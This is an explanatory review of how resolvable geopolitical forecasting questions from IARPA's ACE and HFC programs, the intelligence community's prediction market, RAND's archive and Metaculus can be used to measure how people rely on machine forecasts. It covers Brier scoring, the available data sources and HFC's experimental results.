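# Using resolvable geopolitical forecasting questions to measure how people rely on machine forecasts

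## Why forecasting questions are used to study reliance on machines

A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with fixed answer options, a deadline and a stated way of telling which option came true. Examples are whether a certain prime minister will leave office before April, and how many missiles North Korea will test in August according to a named source. Since 2010, US intelligence agencies have funded several large projects in which people put probabilities on the answers to such questions and receive scores once the outcomes are known. The sponsors mostly wanted better forecasts, but researchers can also use the questions to study how people treat advice from a machine. The researcher shows someone a machine forecast (a probability from a statistical or language model), records how far the person's own forecast moves, and waits for the outcome.

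People worry that analysts will defer to machines too readily, and also that they will dismiss more accurate machines. Neither concern can be substantiated without knowing which forecast was right, and researchers can learn that by waiting for the question to resolve.

Suppose an intelligence analyst writes that a foreign government is losing the loyalty of its army. A language model working from the same reporting rates the army as loyal, and the analyst softens the draft. It may be impossible to tell whether that was a mistake. Even if the government lasts another ten years, the army may have been disloyal but never had a good opportunity to act. The analyst's claim is a strategic judgment, an open-ended assessment of causes, intentions or long-run direction, usually in words and without a deadline or a rule for settling it. Events sometimes show whether such a judgment was right, but a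 researcher can hardly plan a study that depends on this happening.

### The parts of a forecasting question

*Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, lists questions from a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. For question 1135, forecasters estimated the probability that the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, would report more than 250,000 registered refugees from the war in Syria at any point before 1 April 2013.

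Nearly every word of that question affects how it resolves. "Registered" excludes people who crossed a border without registering with anyone. Because the question names UNHCR as the source, it resolves on UNHCR's count, even if the Turkish or Lebanese government reports a different number or the true number of refugees is different. "At any point" means that once the answer is yes, it stays yes even if the count later falls below 250,000.

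The answer options here are yes and no. A companion question was about what the UNHCR figure would be on 1 December 2012, and the options for a question like that have to be ranges that cover every possible number without overlapping. IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2*, a 2019 prize contest, also required that exactly one option come true.

Question 1135 opened on 13 August 2012 and closed on 8 October, almost six months before its deadline. Merkle and Hartman (2018) explain in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that competitors in this tournament kept forecasting each day until the event happened or the deadline passed, so the early closing almost certainly means that the count passed 250,000. A researcher who had shown people a machine forecast in August would have known by the autumn whether those people should have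 relied on it.

The last part of a question is its resolution, which covers when and by what rule someone declares the true answer. For the 2019 contest, IARPA gave each question an authoritative source or procedure for resolving it. It warned that an answer might come a few weeks after the question closed because the official source had to update first.

Forecasting questions are harder to write than they look. One of the tournament's first questions was whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South China Sea or East China Sea by the end of 2011. It closed on 11 December, about three weeks early. The organizers' 2012 version required a "significant" confrontation, with an asterisk on the word, presumably because the first wording had counted a smaller incident than anyone had in mind. Another question, from February 2012, was whether a civil war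 would break out in Syria before 1 April. It had no asterisk and stayed open until the last day of its window. Whether its outcome was correct depends on what one calls a civil war, so a forecaster who understood Syria perfectly could still have lost points.

### Reliance, trust and appropriate reliance

Reliance is how far a forecaster moves her stated forecast toward the machine's. If she gives an event a 40 percent chance, sees a machine forecast of 70 percent, and revises her own to 55 percent, she has moved half the distance, so her weight on the machine is one half.

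Trust is an attitude that a forecaster can report on a questionnaire, and it can differ from what she does. She might think poorly of the model but copy its forecast because she has thirty more questions to answer, or think highly of it but leave her own forecast unchanged because the two already matched. A study that only asks people how much they trust a system therefore does not show whether they follow it.

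Neither term implies praise or blame, but "appropriate reliance" does. It means following the machine when that improves the expected accuracy of the final forecast, and not otherwise. The definition uses expected accuracy because a sensible forecast can turn out badly. Applying it requires a measure of accuracy.

### The Brier score

The measure in most of this work is the Brier score, the squared distance between a probability forecast and what happened. Lower is better. For a yes/no question the simplest version looks only at the probability of yes. Write f for that probability, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

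Brier score, 0 to 1 form = (f − o)²

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, an IARPA program that comes up again below, used a version that runs from 0 to 2. Beger and Ward (2018), in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, give it as a sum over all R answer options, where oᵢ is 1 for the option that came true and 0 for the rest:

Brier score, 0 to 2 form = (f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (f_R − o_R)²

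A forecaster who says 70 percent yes, and so 30 percent no, would score as follows:

- If the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 in the first form, and (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 in the second.
- If it does not: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 in the first form, and (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98 in the second.

On a yes/no question, the second form, which runs from 0 to 2, is always double the first. A uniform guess, which spreads the probability equally over the options, scores 0.25 in the first form and 0.50 in the second regardless of the outcome. The uniform guess does worse with more options. In the second form it scores (R − 1)/R with R options, or about 0.67 with three and 0.80 with five. A score of 0.50 is therefore no better than a uniform guess on a yes/no question but shows some knowledge on a question with five options. In the 2019 contest, IARPA penalized forecasters who skipped a question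 by scoring them as if they had submitted a uniform guess.

Interpreting a Brier score requires knowing whether a document uses the 0 to 2 form or the 0 to 1 form. In *HFC Proposers' Day*, Seth Goldstein (2016), who managed the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, told prospective teams that the best earlier method for pooling human forecasts had reached a Brier score of about 0.15. He translated this as an average forecast of roughly 72 percent for events that happened and 28 percent for events that did not, which is correct in the 0 to 2 form. In the 0 to 1 form, the same score would correspond to only about 61 percent for events that happened.

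When the options have an order, as with ranges of a number, a near miss should get a better score than a wild one. Suppose the options are fewer than 10 attacks, 10 to 20, and more than 20, and a forecaster puts all her probability on the lowest. The formula above gives her a 2, the worst possible score, whether the true count is 12 or 200. The ordered version that Beger and Ward describe splits the scale at each boundary, scores each split as a yes/no question, and averages the results. If the true count is 12, she is wrong about the first split (2) and right about the second (0), so she gets 1. If it is 200, she is wrong about both and gets 2.

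The other refinement deals with time, since people can revise a forecast for as long as the question stays open. The tournament on Moore and colleagues' list had a score for every day, and the scorers averaged the days within each question before averaging across questions. Merkle and Hartman point out that the longest questions would have dominated a single average of all the days.

Now the forecaster who moved from 40 to 55 percent. In the 0 to 1 form, if the event happens, the move improves her score from 0.36 to about 0.20. If it does not happen, the move worsens her score from 0.16 to about 0.30. The outcome alone cannot show whether she was right to move. Suppose, though, that the event had some true probability p, given everything anyone could have known at the time. Her expected score with a forecast f is then

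p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right is the same whatever she says, so all she can do is bring f closer to p. Moving from 40 to 55 was appropriate if p was above 47.5 percent, the midpoint, and a mistake if p was below it. Appropriate reliance is often partial. If p was 60 percent, for example, stopping at 55 was better than going to the machine's 70.

No one can observe p, the true probability of an event, and on any one question a forecaster can make the right decision and score worse for it. This kind of luck tends to average out over many questions, which is a large part of why researchers want forecasting questions. Tournaments produce them by the hundred.

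### ACE, HFC and ICPM

The refugee question comes from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament. In its call for proposals of 30 June 2010, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program*, IARPA planned a four-year effort to collect forecasts from many scattered analysts and combine them into more accurate ones. Funding ran from 2010 to 2015 (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, 2022), and the first questions opened in September 2011. Research teams recruited their own forecasters and competed to beat a plain average of another crowd's forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters, put them in teams and gave the best of them extra weight. ACE studied human forecasts and how to pool them because IARPA reasoned in 2010 that many events that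 matter for national security leave too little data for a statistical forecast, so estimates have to rest on human judgment. Algorithms were used only to combine people's forecasts.

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), also run by IARPA, showed people machine forecasts. According to IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, the call for proposals went out on 12 September 2016 and the program finished in May 2020 after nearly three years of research. IARPA (2017) announced the program publicly on 18 August 2017. Raytheon BBN and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute led the competing teams, and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, helped to test their systems. Goldstein had told the teams beforehand that ACE-style pooling would not count as a hybrid method, even though computers did the pooling. In the first trial, between March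 and September 2018, some forecasters on the team that Beger and Ward worked with saw a machine forecast next to certain questions and others did not. A study of reliance needs this arrangement, which ACE lacked because it gave forecasters no machine forecast to move toward.

IARPA and the Director of National Intelligence's office for Analytic Integrity and Standards launched the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) in 2010 for people with access to the US intelligence agencies' classified network. In a prediction market, people trade shares in outcomes. For example, if a share pays $1 in the event of a North Korean nuclear test and trades at 60 cents, the price implies about a 60 percent chance of a test. The ICPM used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. Samotin and colleagues report an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and say that these were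 more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Funding ran out in 2020. By one interviewee's estimate, analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports by then.

### Rigor against relevance

The tool outperformed the usual product, but when Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about it, 14 gave answers that the researchers read as pointing to a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. The coding was generous, since an answer counted if any one of the three researchers thought it fit. They link this to what other scholars call a "rigor-relevance tradeoff", in which a forecast can be very accurate but too narrow or technical to help with a large decision.

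Rigor here means how objectively and how often a researcher can score a question. Relevance means how close the question is to what analysts and policymakers need to know. More rigorous questions tend to be less relevant. The refugee question is rigorous because it depends on one agency's count and one threshold, but for the same reason its answer reveals little about where Syria was heading. The civil war question is closer to what an official would have wanted to know, but it is much harder to settle fairly. HFC was unlikely to help with this because Goldstein's plans excluded methods for writing better questions from the program.

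A forecasting question can be relevant to policy and resolvable without testing whether forecasters understand the causes of events. In June 2012, ACE's forecasters began work on the question of when Bashar al-Assad would leave office as president of Syria. This was about as close to policy as a resolvable question gets, and it closed at the end of March 2013 with Assad still in power. A forecaster could have scored very well on it while being badly mistaken about why Assad stayed in power, which is much of what an analyst would have had to explain.

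## Choosing where the questions come from

Writing new forecasting questions for a study of reliance is slow and easy to get wrong, and it leaves the researcher with no record of how other people answered them. Most researchers would rather take questions from an old tournament or a running platform. The choice of source matters because few of them have shown people a machine forecast, and the ones with the most suitable forecasters do not publish their data.

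| Source | Size | Time to resolution | Who answers | Machine forecast shown? | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, 2011–2015 | Roughly 500 questions | Weeks to months | Volunteers | No | Yes, on Harvard Dataverse |
| HFC, second trial, 2019 | 398 questions | Two weeks to eight months, mean 87 days | 547 paid online workers, plus 538 in a control group | On 177 questions, to some forecasters | Yes, in two Harvard Dataverse deposits |
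| ICPM, 2010–2020 | About 190,000 forecasts | Mostly several months to a year | Government staff and contractors with top-secret clearance | No | No |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative and its predecessors (closed) | 409 questions, 298 of them scored | Often six months | Analysts, subject experts and the public | No, but AI summaries of other forecasters' reasons | Outcomes and the crowd's forecasts |
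| Cosmic Bazaar (UK), from 2020 | 19,000 forecasts by November 2021 | Unclear | UK officials and some allies | No sign of it | No |
| Metaculus (running) | New questions all the time | Weeks to years | Anyone, and bots | Bots enter their own contests | Questions and outcomes |

### The two IARPA tournaments

The Good Judgment Project put roughly 500 questions to its forecasters over ACE's four years and later deposited their individual forecasts on Harvard Dataverse, a public archive for research data. The data include no machine forecasts, so they cannot show how people rely on them, but they can serve as a baseline. Forecasters often revise their forecasts in response to news or further thought, so a researcher who sees someone move toward a machine forecast needs to know roughly how far people move without one.

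HFC's second trial, which ran from April to November 2019, is the best public source for a study of reliance. Its 398 questions stayed open for between two weeks and the full eight months, with a mean of 87 days. Of these, 205 had two answer options and 193 had three to five. In 154 of the 193, the options had a natural order, such as numeric ranges. The subjects included oil prices, flu cases, earthquakes, battle deaths and elections.

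The 547 forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts and could win prizes for accuracy. They worked on SAGE, the system the University of Southern California's team built for the competition. Another 538 people from the same pool served as a control group on a separate platform.

About 45 percent of the questions were tied to a data series, such as a country's interest rate. SAGE could look up the series and project it forward with a statistical model, usually ARIMA, which extrapolates from a series' past values. Other questions, such as whether a leader will resign, had no such series. SAGE's builders made models for some of these, but the models covered few of the questions or forecast poorly. The builders used them to pool forecasts but did not put them on the charts. Charts and model forecasts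 were available for only 177 of the 398 questions.

This is a serious limitation. The other 221 questions showed no machine forecast, so nobody could follow or ignore one. The 177 questions that did show one also look least like strategic judgments. A statistical forecast needs a well-kept data series, and analysts are seldom asked for their opinion on questions that such a series can answer. IARPA's summary of the program, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC)*, acknowledges the underlying problem that machine approaches often cope badly with idiosyncratic or newly emerging issues.

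It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Someone forecasting interest rates from a chart can see roughly what the model is doing and probably has little private knowledge to set against it. Someone forecasting a president's resignation may have read about his quarrels with the army. She might give the machine less weight because she has her own explanation of events, or more weight because she doubts her own judgment. The HFC data don't show which is the case, so a researcher should not assume that the weight people gave the machine on the 177 questions would hold for the other 221, let alone for an essay on whether a regime is stable.

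Two of the trial's rules also affect what the data mean. First, IARPA did not let the teams choose or tune models by hand for individual questions, and the teams sometimes learned of a new data source only a couple of hours before the question went up. Simple models therefore produced the machine forecasts in a hurry, and a few were very bad, which is useful for testing whether people notice a bad forecast. Second, forecasters picked their own questions, while SAGE pushed neglected questions up the list and hid the popular ones. The average weight people gave the machine may therefore differ between two questions only because different people chose to answer them.

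Data from both halves of the trial are on Harvard Dataverse. One deposit has SAGE's data, including the models' output and the forecasts, activity and scores of the people who used SAGE. The other has the control group's forecasts and the details of the questions and their resolutions. Rescoring the SAGE forecasters with a different rule requires both deposits.

### The intelligence agencies' own market

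The ICPM's participants would suit a study of intelligence analysts. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, describe it as a voluntary marketplace for government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance. Of the thousands who joined, several hundred traded regularly. The administrators settled questions using outlets such as BBC News and Reuters, or at least two independent reports. Newspapers reported many of the outcomes, even though the market itself was secret.

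Even with full access, a researcher would have had trouble measuring reliance on such a platform. A trader who buys at 60 cents shows only that she thinks the event is more than 60 percent likely. She may think 65 or 95, and how much she buys depends partly on how many points she has left. To measure how much weight a person gives the machine's forecast, a researcher needs the person's own forecast from before and after seeing it. A prediction poll, in which people type in their probabilities, can supply both. Ciocca and colleagues prefer polls to markets because a market can reward good timing more than accurate forecasting.

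No organization took permanent responsibility for the ICPM. According to Samotin and colleagues, the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, took it over and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system lay outside their job of developing new methods. The agencies did not permanently adopt ACE's methods either. They circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material, but none of the 25 interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts from prediction polls into finished reports.

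Bureaucratic politics, cited by 15 interviewees, was a slightly more common explanation than lack of interest in numerical probabilities, which came up in 14 interviews. No office was responsible for getting new methods adopted across the agencies, and analysts gained nothing professionally by citing the market. Some may have feared it, and one interviewee could see why mid-level bureaucrats would dislike a system that recorded where they had been wrong. Twelve interviewees thought that analysts and officials did not know how accurate the tools were. One said he had ignored the tools as an analyst because he took the participants for "people who were bored in the IC who did not have an actual job".

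Only two interviewees blamed a lack of transparency, but Samotin and colleagues caution that people might have formed stronger views on this if the tools had been more widely used. When they asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in an intelligence report, most of the answers were about the method behind it. So being unable to see the reasoning behind the forecasts might well become a problem once analysts started using them.

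These counts are less reliable than they look. The researchers found most of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects and academic contacts, so the sample leaves out people with no knowledge of the platforms. Their main question was also how to make new forecasting initiatives last, rather than why the old ones failed. When an interviewee recommended finding a senior champion, the researchers had to infer the cause of failure from the suggested remedy. Ciocca and colleagues also report 25 interviews, but these seem to be the same ones, since at least one quotation is nearly identical. The two papers should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

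The ICPM's fate shows that a typical experiment on reliance leaves out whether people seek out the machine forecast at all. In an experiment, the forecast is on the screen and the participant has to respond to it, even if only by scrolling past. Analysts had to look up the ICPM and then decide to cite it. A study could find that analysts give a machine half the weight in their final forecasts, while the same machine has no influence on their work because nobody opens it. Fifteen interviewees favored requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. Such a rule would make ordinary work more like the experiment, although some of the other interviewees expected analysts to treat it as a box to tick.

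### Did amateurs beat analysts by 30 percent?

The evidence does not support the conclusion that researchers can do without professional analysts because trained amateurs are better. A researcher might draw that conclusion from the most famous claim about ACE, which is that its top forecasters, working from public information, beat intelligence analysts with access to classified material by about 30 percent.

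The claim is hard to check because much of the underlying data is classified. The number became public when someone leaked it to the newspaper columnist David Ignatius, and the agencies never denied it. Ciocca and colleagues, who put the margin at 25 to 30 percent, cite a 2015 interview with Philip Tetlock, who co-led the winning team. Samotin and colleagues also say that ACE's forecasts were more accurate than the ICPM's, and cite Tetlock's book. Tetlock may be right, but both citations rely on him, so they don't independently confirm the claim.

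The 30 percent margin presumably refers to the average error score, so it would be something like a Brier score of 0.14 against 0.20. It does not mean that the amateurs were right 30 percent more often.

The Good Judgment Project and the ICPM differed in much more than who took part. The Good Judgment Project's forecasts reflected its training, teams and weighting as well as its people, while the ICPM produced a market price. Markets work well when many people trade, but the ICPM ran on a classified network, which limited who could. Its several hundred regular traders were spread over all the open questions, so some prices probably went stale. Part of the gap may therefore come from how each platform combined its forecasts, and would have appeared even if the same people had used both.

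Another objection is that intelligence analysts specialize, while the questions covered the whole world, so an expert on politics in the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the ruble. If this was common, the ICPM never tested specialists on their own subjects. However, participants chose which questions to answer, and they might have kept to what they knew or treated the market as a break from it. Nobody outside the agencies seems to know which, so the objection weakens the claim but doesn't refute it.

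Even so, a well-run public poll probably outperformed a thinly traded classified market, which is a good reason not to use ICPM prices as a stand-in for expert judgment. We can infer little from this about how well a specialist would forecast on her own subject, or how she would treat a machine forecast that differed from her own.

### What still exists in late 2026

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, the most useful American platform, has closed. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University, moved to the University of Maryland as INFER, and then went to RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government. RAND launched it under its own name in September 2024 (RAND, 2024) and in May 2025 still aimed to make it "the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions" (RAND, 2025). The site is now a read-only archive, which lists 3,433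 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts over seven seasons but gives no closing date.

The archive has 298 scored questions, each with its outcome and a record of how the crowd's forecast changed while the question was open. The forecasters also wrote 183,752 rationales, but RAND does not list these or the individual forecasts among what it has preserved. A researcher can therefore see the crowd's forecast in a given week but cannot follow one person's revisions.

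In 2021 Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announced that the National Intelligence Council would launch a new forecasting platform the following year. Ciocca and colleagues expected two official sites to join INFER, the public one, in 2022 and serve civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. There seems to be no public evidence that either site opened. The people they interviewed put the chance that the US government would adopt a crowdsourced forecasting platform within five to ten years at 74 percent on average. That period ends in 2032, but "adopt" was not defined, so people may disagree about whether it has happened.

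As of October 2026, no internal US market is publicly known to be running, though a classified one could exist. IARPA does not appear to have started a public successor to HFC either. Interest in forecasting continues. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026) explains to intelligence analysts how forecasting could fit with the methods they already use, but it does not provide a supply of questions.

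Cosmic Bazaar, a British prediction poll for officials, started in 2020. By April 2021 it had drawn 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries. It ranked them by accuracy and offered no other reward. At some point it and INFER ran a joint set of questions, which RAND listed as a topic on its site. Ciocca and colleagues give no figures later than November 2021, and it is unclear whether the platform is still active.

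Metaculus, a public forecasting site, is active and is the only place on this list where people and modern AI systems regularly answer the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes quarterly contests designed to find out whether a team of professional forecasters or a team of the best bots forecasts better. The two teams compete separately, so the results do not show whether a person who saw a bot's forecast would follow it.

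### Which source suits which study

HFC's second trial is the obvious choice for studying reliance without recruiting participants. It already has participants, machine forecasts and outcomes, and SAGE made its machine forecasts before the outcomes were known.

A study of how people rely on a language model's forecasts needs questions whose answers were unknown when the model was trained and are still unknown when people see its forecasts. Suppose a researcher instead asks a current model to forecast ACE's questions about Syria. The model's training data include accounts of how the war went, so its forecasts would partly recall what happened. She would be measuring reliance on a model whose accuracy is inflated by memory, among people who may also remember the answers or look them up. In practice, she needs to take live questions from a site like Metaculus or write new ones. If they resolve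 about as quickly as HFC's did, she will wait around three months for a typical answer.

Live questions also have a drawback, because participants can get help from a machine before the researcher offers any. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, Joseph Matveyenko, one of the most accurate forecasters in a RAND tournament, describes running time-series models and using RAND's in-house chatbot to help write the code. If participants work like this at home, their "own" forecasts already contain some machine advice, and the weight they then give the researcher's machine forecast will be misleading. ACE's forecasters could not have used a chatbot, so their data are a cleaner record of unaided judgment than a researcher could easily collect online today.

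A study of professional analysts needs a partner inside government. Cosmic Bazaar, if it is still running, would suit such a study better than a revived ICPM, because its users state probabilities directly. Without a partner, a researcher can recruit analysts one at a time and give them public questions, but the analysts would not have their classified sources or normal working conditions.

The RAND archive is most useful as a model for writing new questions, because its questions were meant to serve policymakers. RAND asked some of them repeatedly. For example, it had forecasters estimate the chance that Iran would attack US forces with missiles or aircraft in the next six months, and scored the forecasts a month at a time. Repeating a question lets a researcher see whether people's reliance on the machine changes as they gain experience with a familiar problem. But six-month windows that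 start a month apart share five months, so a single attack could settle six versions of the question. A year of monthly versions therefore provides far fewer than twelve independent tests of whether following the machine was wise.

Copying the archive will not remove the tendency to choose easily measured subjects. Chris Adams, another successful forecaster in the RAND tournament, thought that questions about very unlikely events had little practical value. He would replace a question about whether there will be a drone strike with one about how many drones Americans will register, because the aviation authority publishes monthly figures. This is sensible advice for getting informative forecasts, but a study that followed it throughout would end up with questions like HFC's 177, where a statistical model has a series to extrapolate and the analyst has little to add. Language models can produce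 a probability for any question that can be put into words, including whether a president will resign. A researcher who uses one can therefore choose questions for their closeness to analysts' work, without first checking that somebody publishes the data.

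## Setting up the comparison: who sees the machine forecast

The simplest experiment shows the machine's forecasts to a random half of the participants and hides them from the rest. HFC's second trial had four groups, which also differed in ways unrelated to the machine. Its researchers published enough detail for readers to work out which comparisons are valid.

Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, describe the four groups:

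- The control group (538 people) saw no charts and no machine forecasts. HFC's testing team ran it on a separate site.
- The charts arm (190 people) used SAGE and saw a chart of the relevant data series.
- The model arm (158 people) saw the same charts with a model's forecast drawn on them.
- The adjustable arm (199 people) saw charts and forecasts and could change the model's settings.

People on SAGE joined one of the three arms at random. The arms differed only on the 177 questions with charts.

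### What the model did

The model arm's forecasts came from ARIMA. *SAGE* (Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the kind of question ARIMA could forecast: would Japan's Nikkei 225 share index close below 20,550 on 11 January 2019, between 20,550 and 21,750, or above 21,750? The software turned its projection for that date into probabilities by treating the model's errors as following a bell curve. Suppose the projection was 21,150 with a standard deviation of 600. Each boundary is one standard deviation away, so the middle range gets about 68 percent and each of the others about 16 percent.

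Beger and Ward point out that if a source publishes monthly, a question that stays open for a month or two may get only one or two distinct forecasts from the model. Someone reading the news, by contrast, can update their forecast every day.

Unlike earlier comparisons of people and models, HFC had a ban from IARPA on tuning models by hand. In the earlier comparisons, analysts had produced the model forecasts themselves, so a good "machine" forecast might have owed a lot to the analyst who picked the data. Goldstein wanted systems that would deliver forecasts continuously without such help. He planned 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in ACE, so that teams would have to save human effort for the questions that most needed it. The ban also means that people who followed a SAGE forecast were relying on a machine rather than on the judgment of an analyst behind it.

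### Why let people adjust the model?

The adjustable arm was an attempt to reduce algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a statistical forecast in favor of a less accurate human one, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, had found that people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. The study had 288 people forecast how 20 high school students had ranked on a math test, and offered them a model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most participants had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. Only 32 percent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and they moved its forecasts by less than 5 percentiles on average.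 The group that could make adjustments also forecast more accurately than the group that could not.

SAGE's adjustable arm let people choose among four models and change how much past data the model used. They could also enter their own central estimate and margin of error, which the software turned into probabilities. They very rarely used any of these options. The arm's average score was slightly better than the model arm's, but it did poorly on the questions with charts, the only ones with a model to adjust.

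This does not refute Dietvorst and colleagues, because the two experiments gave people different choices. On SAGE, even people in the ordinary model arm could copy the model's forecast, ignore it or move partway toward it. They already had the freedom that mattered in the math test experiment, and the adjustable arm added only some menus.

Whether people prefer human or machine forecasts may depend a good deal on how a study presents them. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, start from a conflict in earlier research. When people forecast from a set of clues, such as details about students, they prefer algorithms until they get feedback on outcomes, and then prefer human judgment. Studies of time series had found the opposite. Harvey and De Baets suggest this could be because the first kind of study asked people to choose between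 two forecasts, while the second gave them one as advice. An analyst who reads a machine forecast before writing her own is taking advice, so a study of her reliance should present the forecast as advice.

### What made the pooled forecast better?

HFC's headline result is about pooled forecasts. SAGE's best official entry had a Brier score of 0.3065, on the scale from 0 to 2, and the control's best had 0.3398. The gap of 0.0333, about 10 percent, is presumably what IARPA means by "a 10 percent increase in accuracy over baseline". Relative to how much scores varied, the gap was small (d = 0.126, about an eighth of a standard deviation). Each score is the best of that side's 40 official entries, so both are partly the result of good luck.

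The review *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes a system in which forecasters could interact with algorithmic predictions, and reports that this approach was more accurate than human forecasters alone. This is true of SAGE's pooled forecast, but there is much weaker support for the claim that people forecast better because they used the machine's advice.

Benjamin and colleagues traced the sources of the gap by rerunning the pooling with different methods and forecasts. Applying SAGE's pooling method to the control group's forecasts gave an advantage of about 0.01, or 31 percent of the gap. Poolers often push the average toward 0 or 100 percent because averages of many opinions tend to be too cautious, and SAGE's best entry differed mainly in pushing less far than the control's. Also adding SAGE's own forecasters to the control group's brought the advantage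 to 0.032, or 97 percent of the gap. SAGE's winning entry had used both groups, a total of 1,085 people, while the control had 538. Feeding the models' forecasts directly into the pool supplied the last 3 percent.

The machine may have contributed more than 3 percent, because the human share includes whatever people gained from seeing model forecasts. Of the 547 people on SAGE, 357 were in arms that showed these forecasts. The human share also includes the effects of charts, training and having more people, and the reconstruction cannot separate any of these effects.

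Another analysis by Benjamin and colleagues comes closer. On questions where their strongest model was available, pools of people who could see model forecasts had Brier scores 6 percent better than pools of people who could not. Adding the models at the pooling stage improved scores by another 2 to 3 percent. None of these effects was statistically significant by itself. The models were more clearly useful when forecasters were scarce, since accuracy fell less with the models included when the researchers removed people from the pool at random.

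### Did individuals forecast better?

To compare people who had answered different questions, Benjamin and colleagues standardized the scores on each question to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that hard questions would not dominate. Negative scores are better than average.

| Group | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
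| Model | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group, which had no charts or models, had the best mean and median scores. Lower scores are better, and the model arm led only at the 25th percentile. On the questions with charts, skilled forecasters who saw model forecasts scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for the control. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that access to a model helps skilled forecasters but not average ones.

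The table is weak evidence for this claim, though it may be true. "Skilled" appears to mean scoring in the best quarter, which partly selects for luck. The model arm also had the most widely spread scores, with a standard deviation of 1.143, while every other group's was below 1. A wider spread makes the best quarter look better and the worst quarter look worse, even if the machine doesn't help on average. The spread could be wider because some people followed the model in making confident forecasts, which score very well when right and very badly when wrong.

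Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) used a better method in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*. They ranked people's skill on 126 separate questions that had no machine forecasts, so nobody could rank as skilled just by getting lucky while using the model.

Training had a clearer effect. In their second active week, some SAGE forecasters took a cartoon course of about 30 minutes on probability, how the models worked, and how to avoid trusting them too much or too little. The others read popular articles about forecasting. The trained group was no more accurate than the others before the course, but was more accurate afterwards (d = 0.56). This figure is not comparable to the 0.126 for the pooled forecast, since it presumably describes differences between people, while the 0.126 describes differences between pooling methods. The course also taught general forecasting,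 which alone could explain the improvement, so the result does not show that people learned to use the models well.

### Worse results in the first trial

The results of the 2018 trial were less favorable to the machine. Across the forecasts that Beger and Ward analyzed, the average Brier score was 0.39 for the machine, 0.43 for the paid online workers and 0.32 for the unpaid volunteers. But the machine answered only 49 of the 156 questions. On those 49, the paid workers did about as well as the machine, scoring 0.39 when they didn't see its forecasts and 0.38 when they did. The volunteers were more accurate than the machine whether or not they saw its forecasts.

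Volunteers who saw the model's forecasts as well as charts did worse than those who saw only charts, averaging 0.37 against 0.25 over all questions. The forecasts may not have caused this gap, because it was just as large on questions with no data, where neither group saw a chart or a forecast (0.38 against 0.26). Beger and Ward consider whether charts taught people to check base rates on other questions too, but they find evidence against this as well and leave the gap unexplained. The two groups may simply have contained different kinds of people. The organizers brought in paid workers two months into the trial but assigned none of them to the charts arm, so only the volunteers allow a direct comparison.

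On ten questions, the machine did better than every human group, scoring 55 percent better than the average of all the groups. Volunteers who saw its forecasts should have done very well if they had followed them, but they scored 24 percent worse than average, while volunteers who saw only charts scored 4 percent better. Here, unlike in most cases, accuracy is evidence about reliance, because people who had copied these forecasts could not have scored so badly.

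Another question suggests the opposite. SAGE used the wrong data for Iraq's oil production in May 2018, so the chart put production in the wrong answer range. Volunteers who saw the chart and the model's forecast averaged 0.45, while those who saw only the chart averaged 0.07. Perhaps the forecast made the bad data more convincing. But the 0.07 average comes from only five forecasts, so it is weak evidence.

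### Accuracy and reliance are different results

In most cases, accuracy does not show whether people followed the machine. Suppose an event has a true probability of 50 percent, a forecaster's initial estimate is 40 percent, and the machine forecast is 60 percent. If she changes her estimate to 60, her weight on the machine forecast is 1, but her expected Brier score stays the same because both estimates are ten points off.

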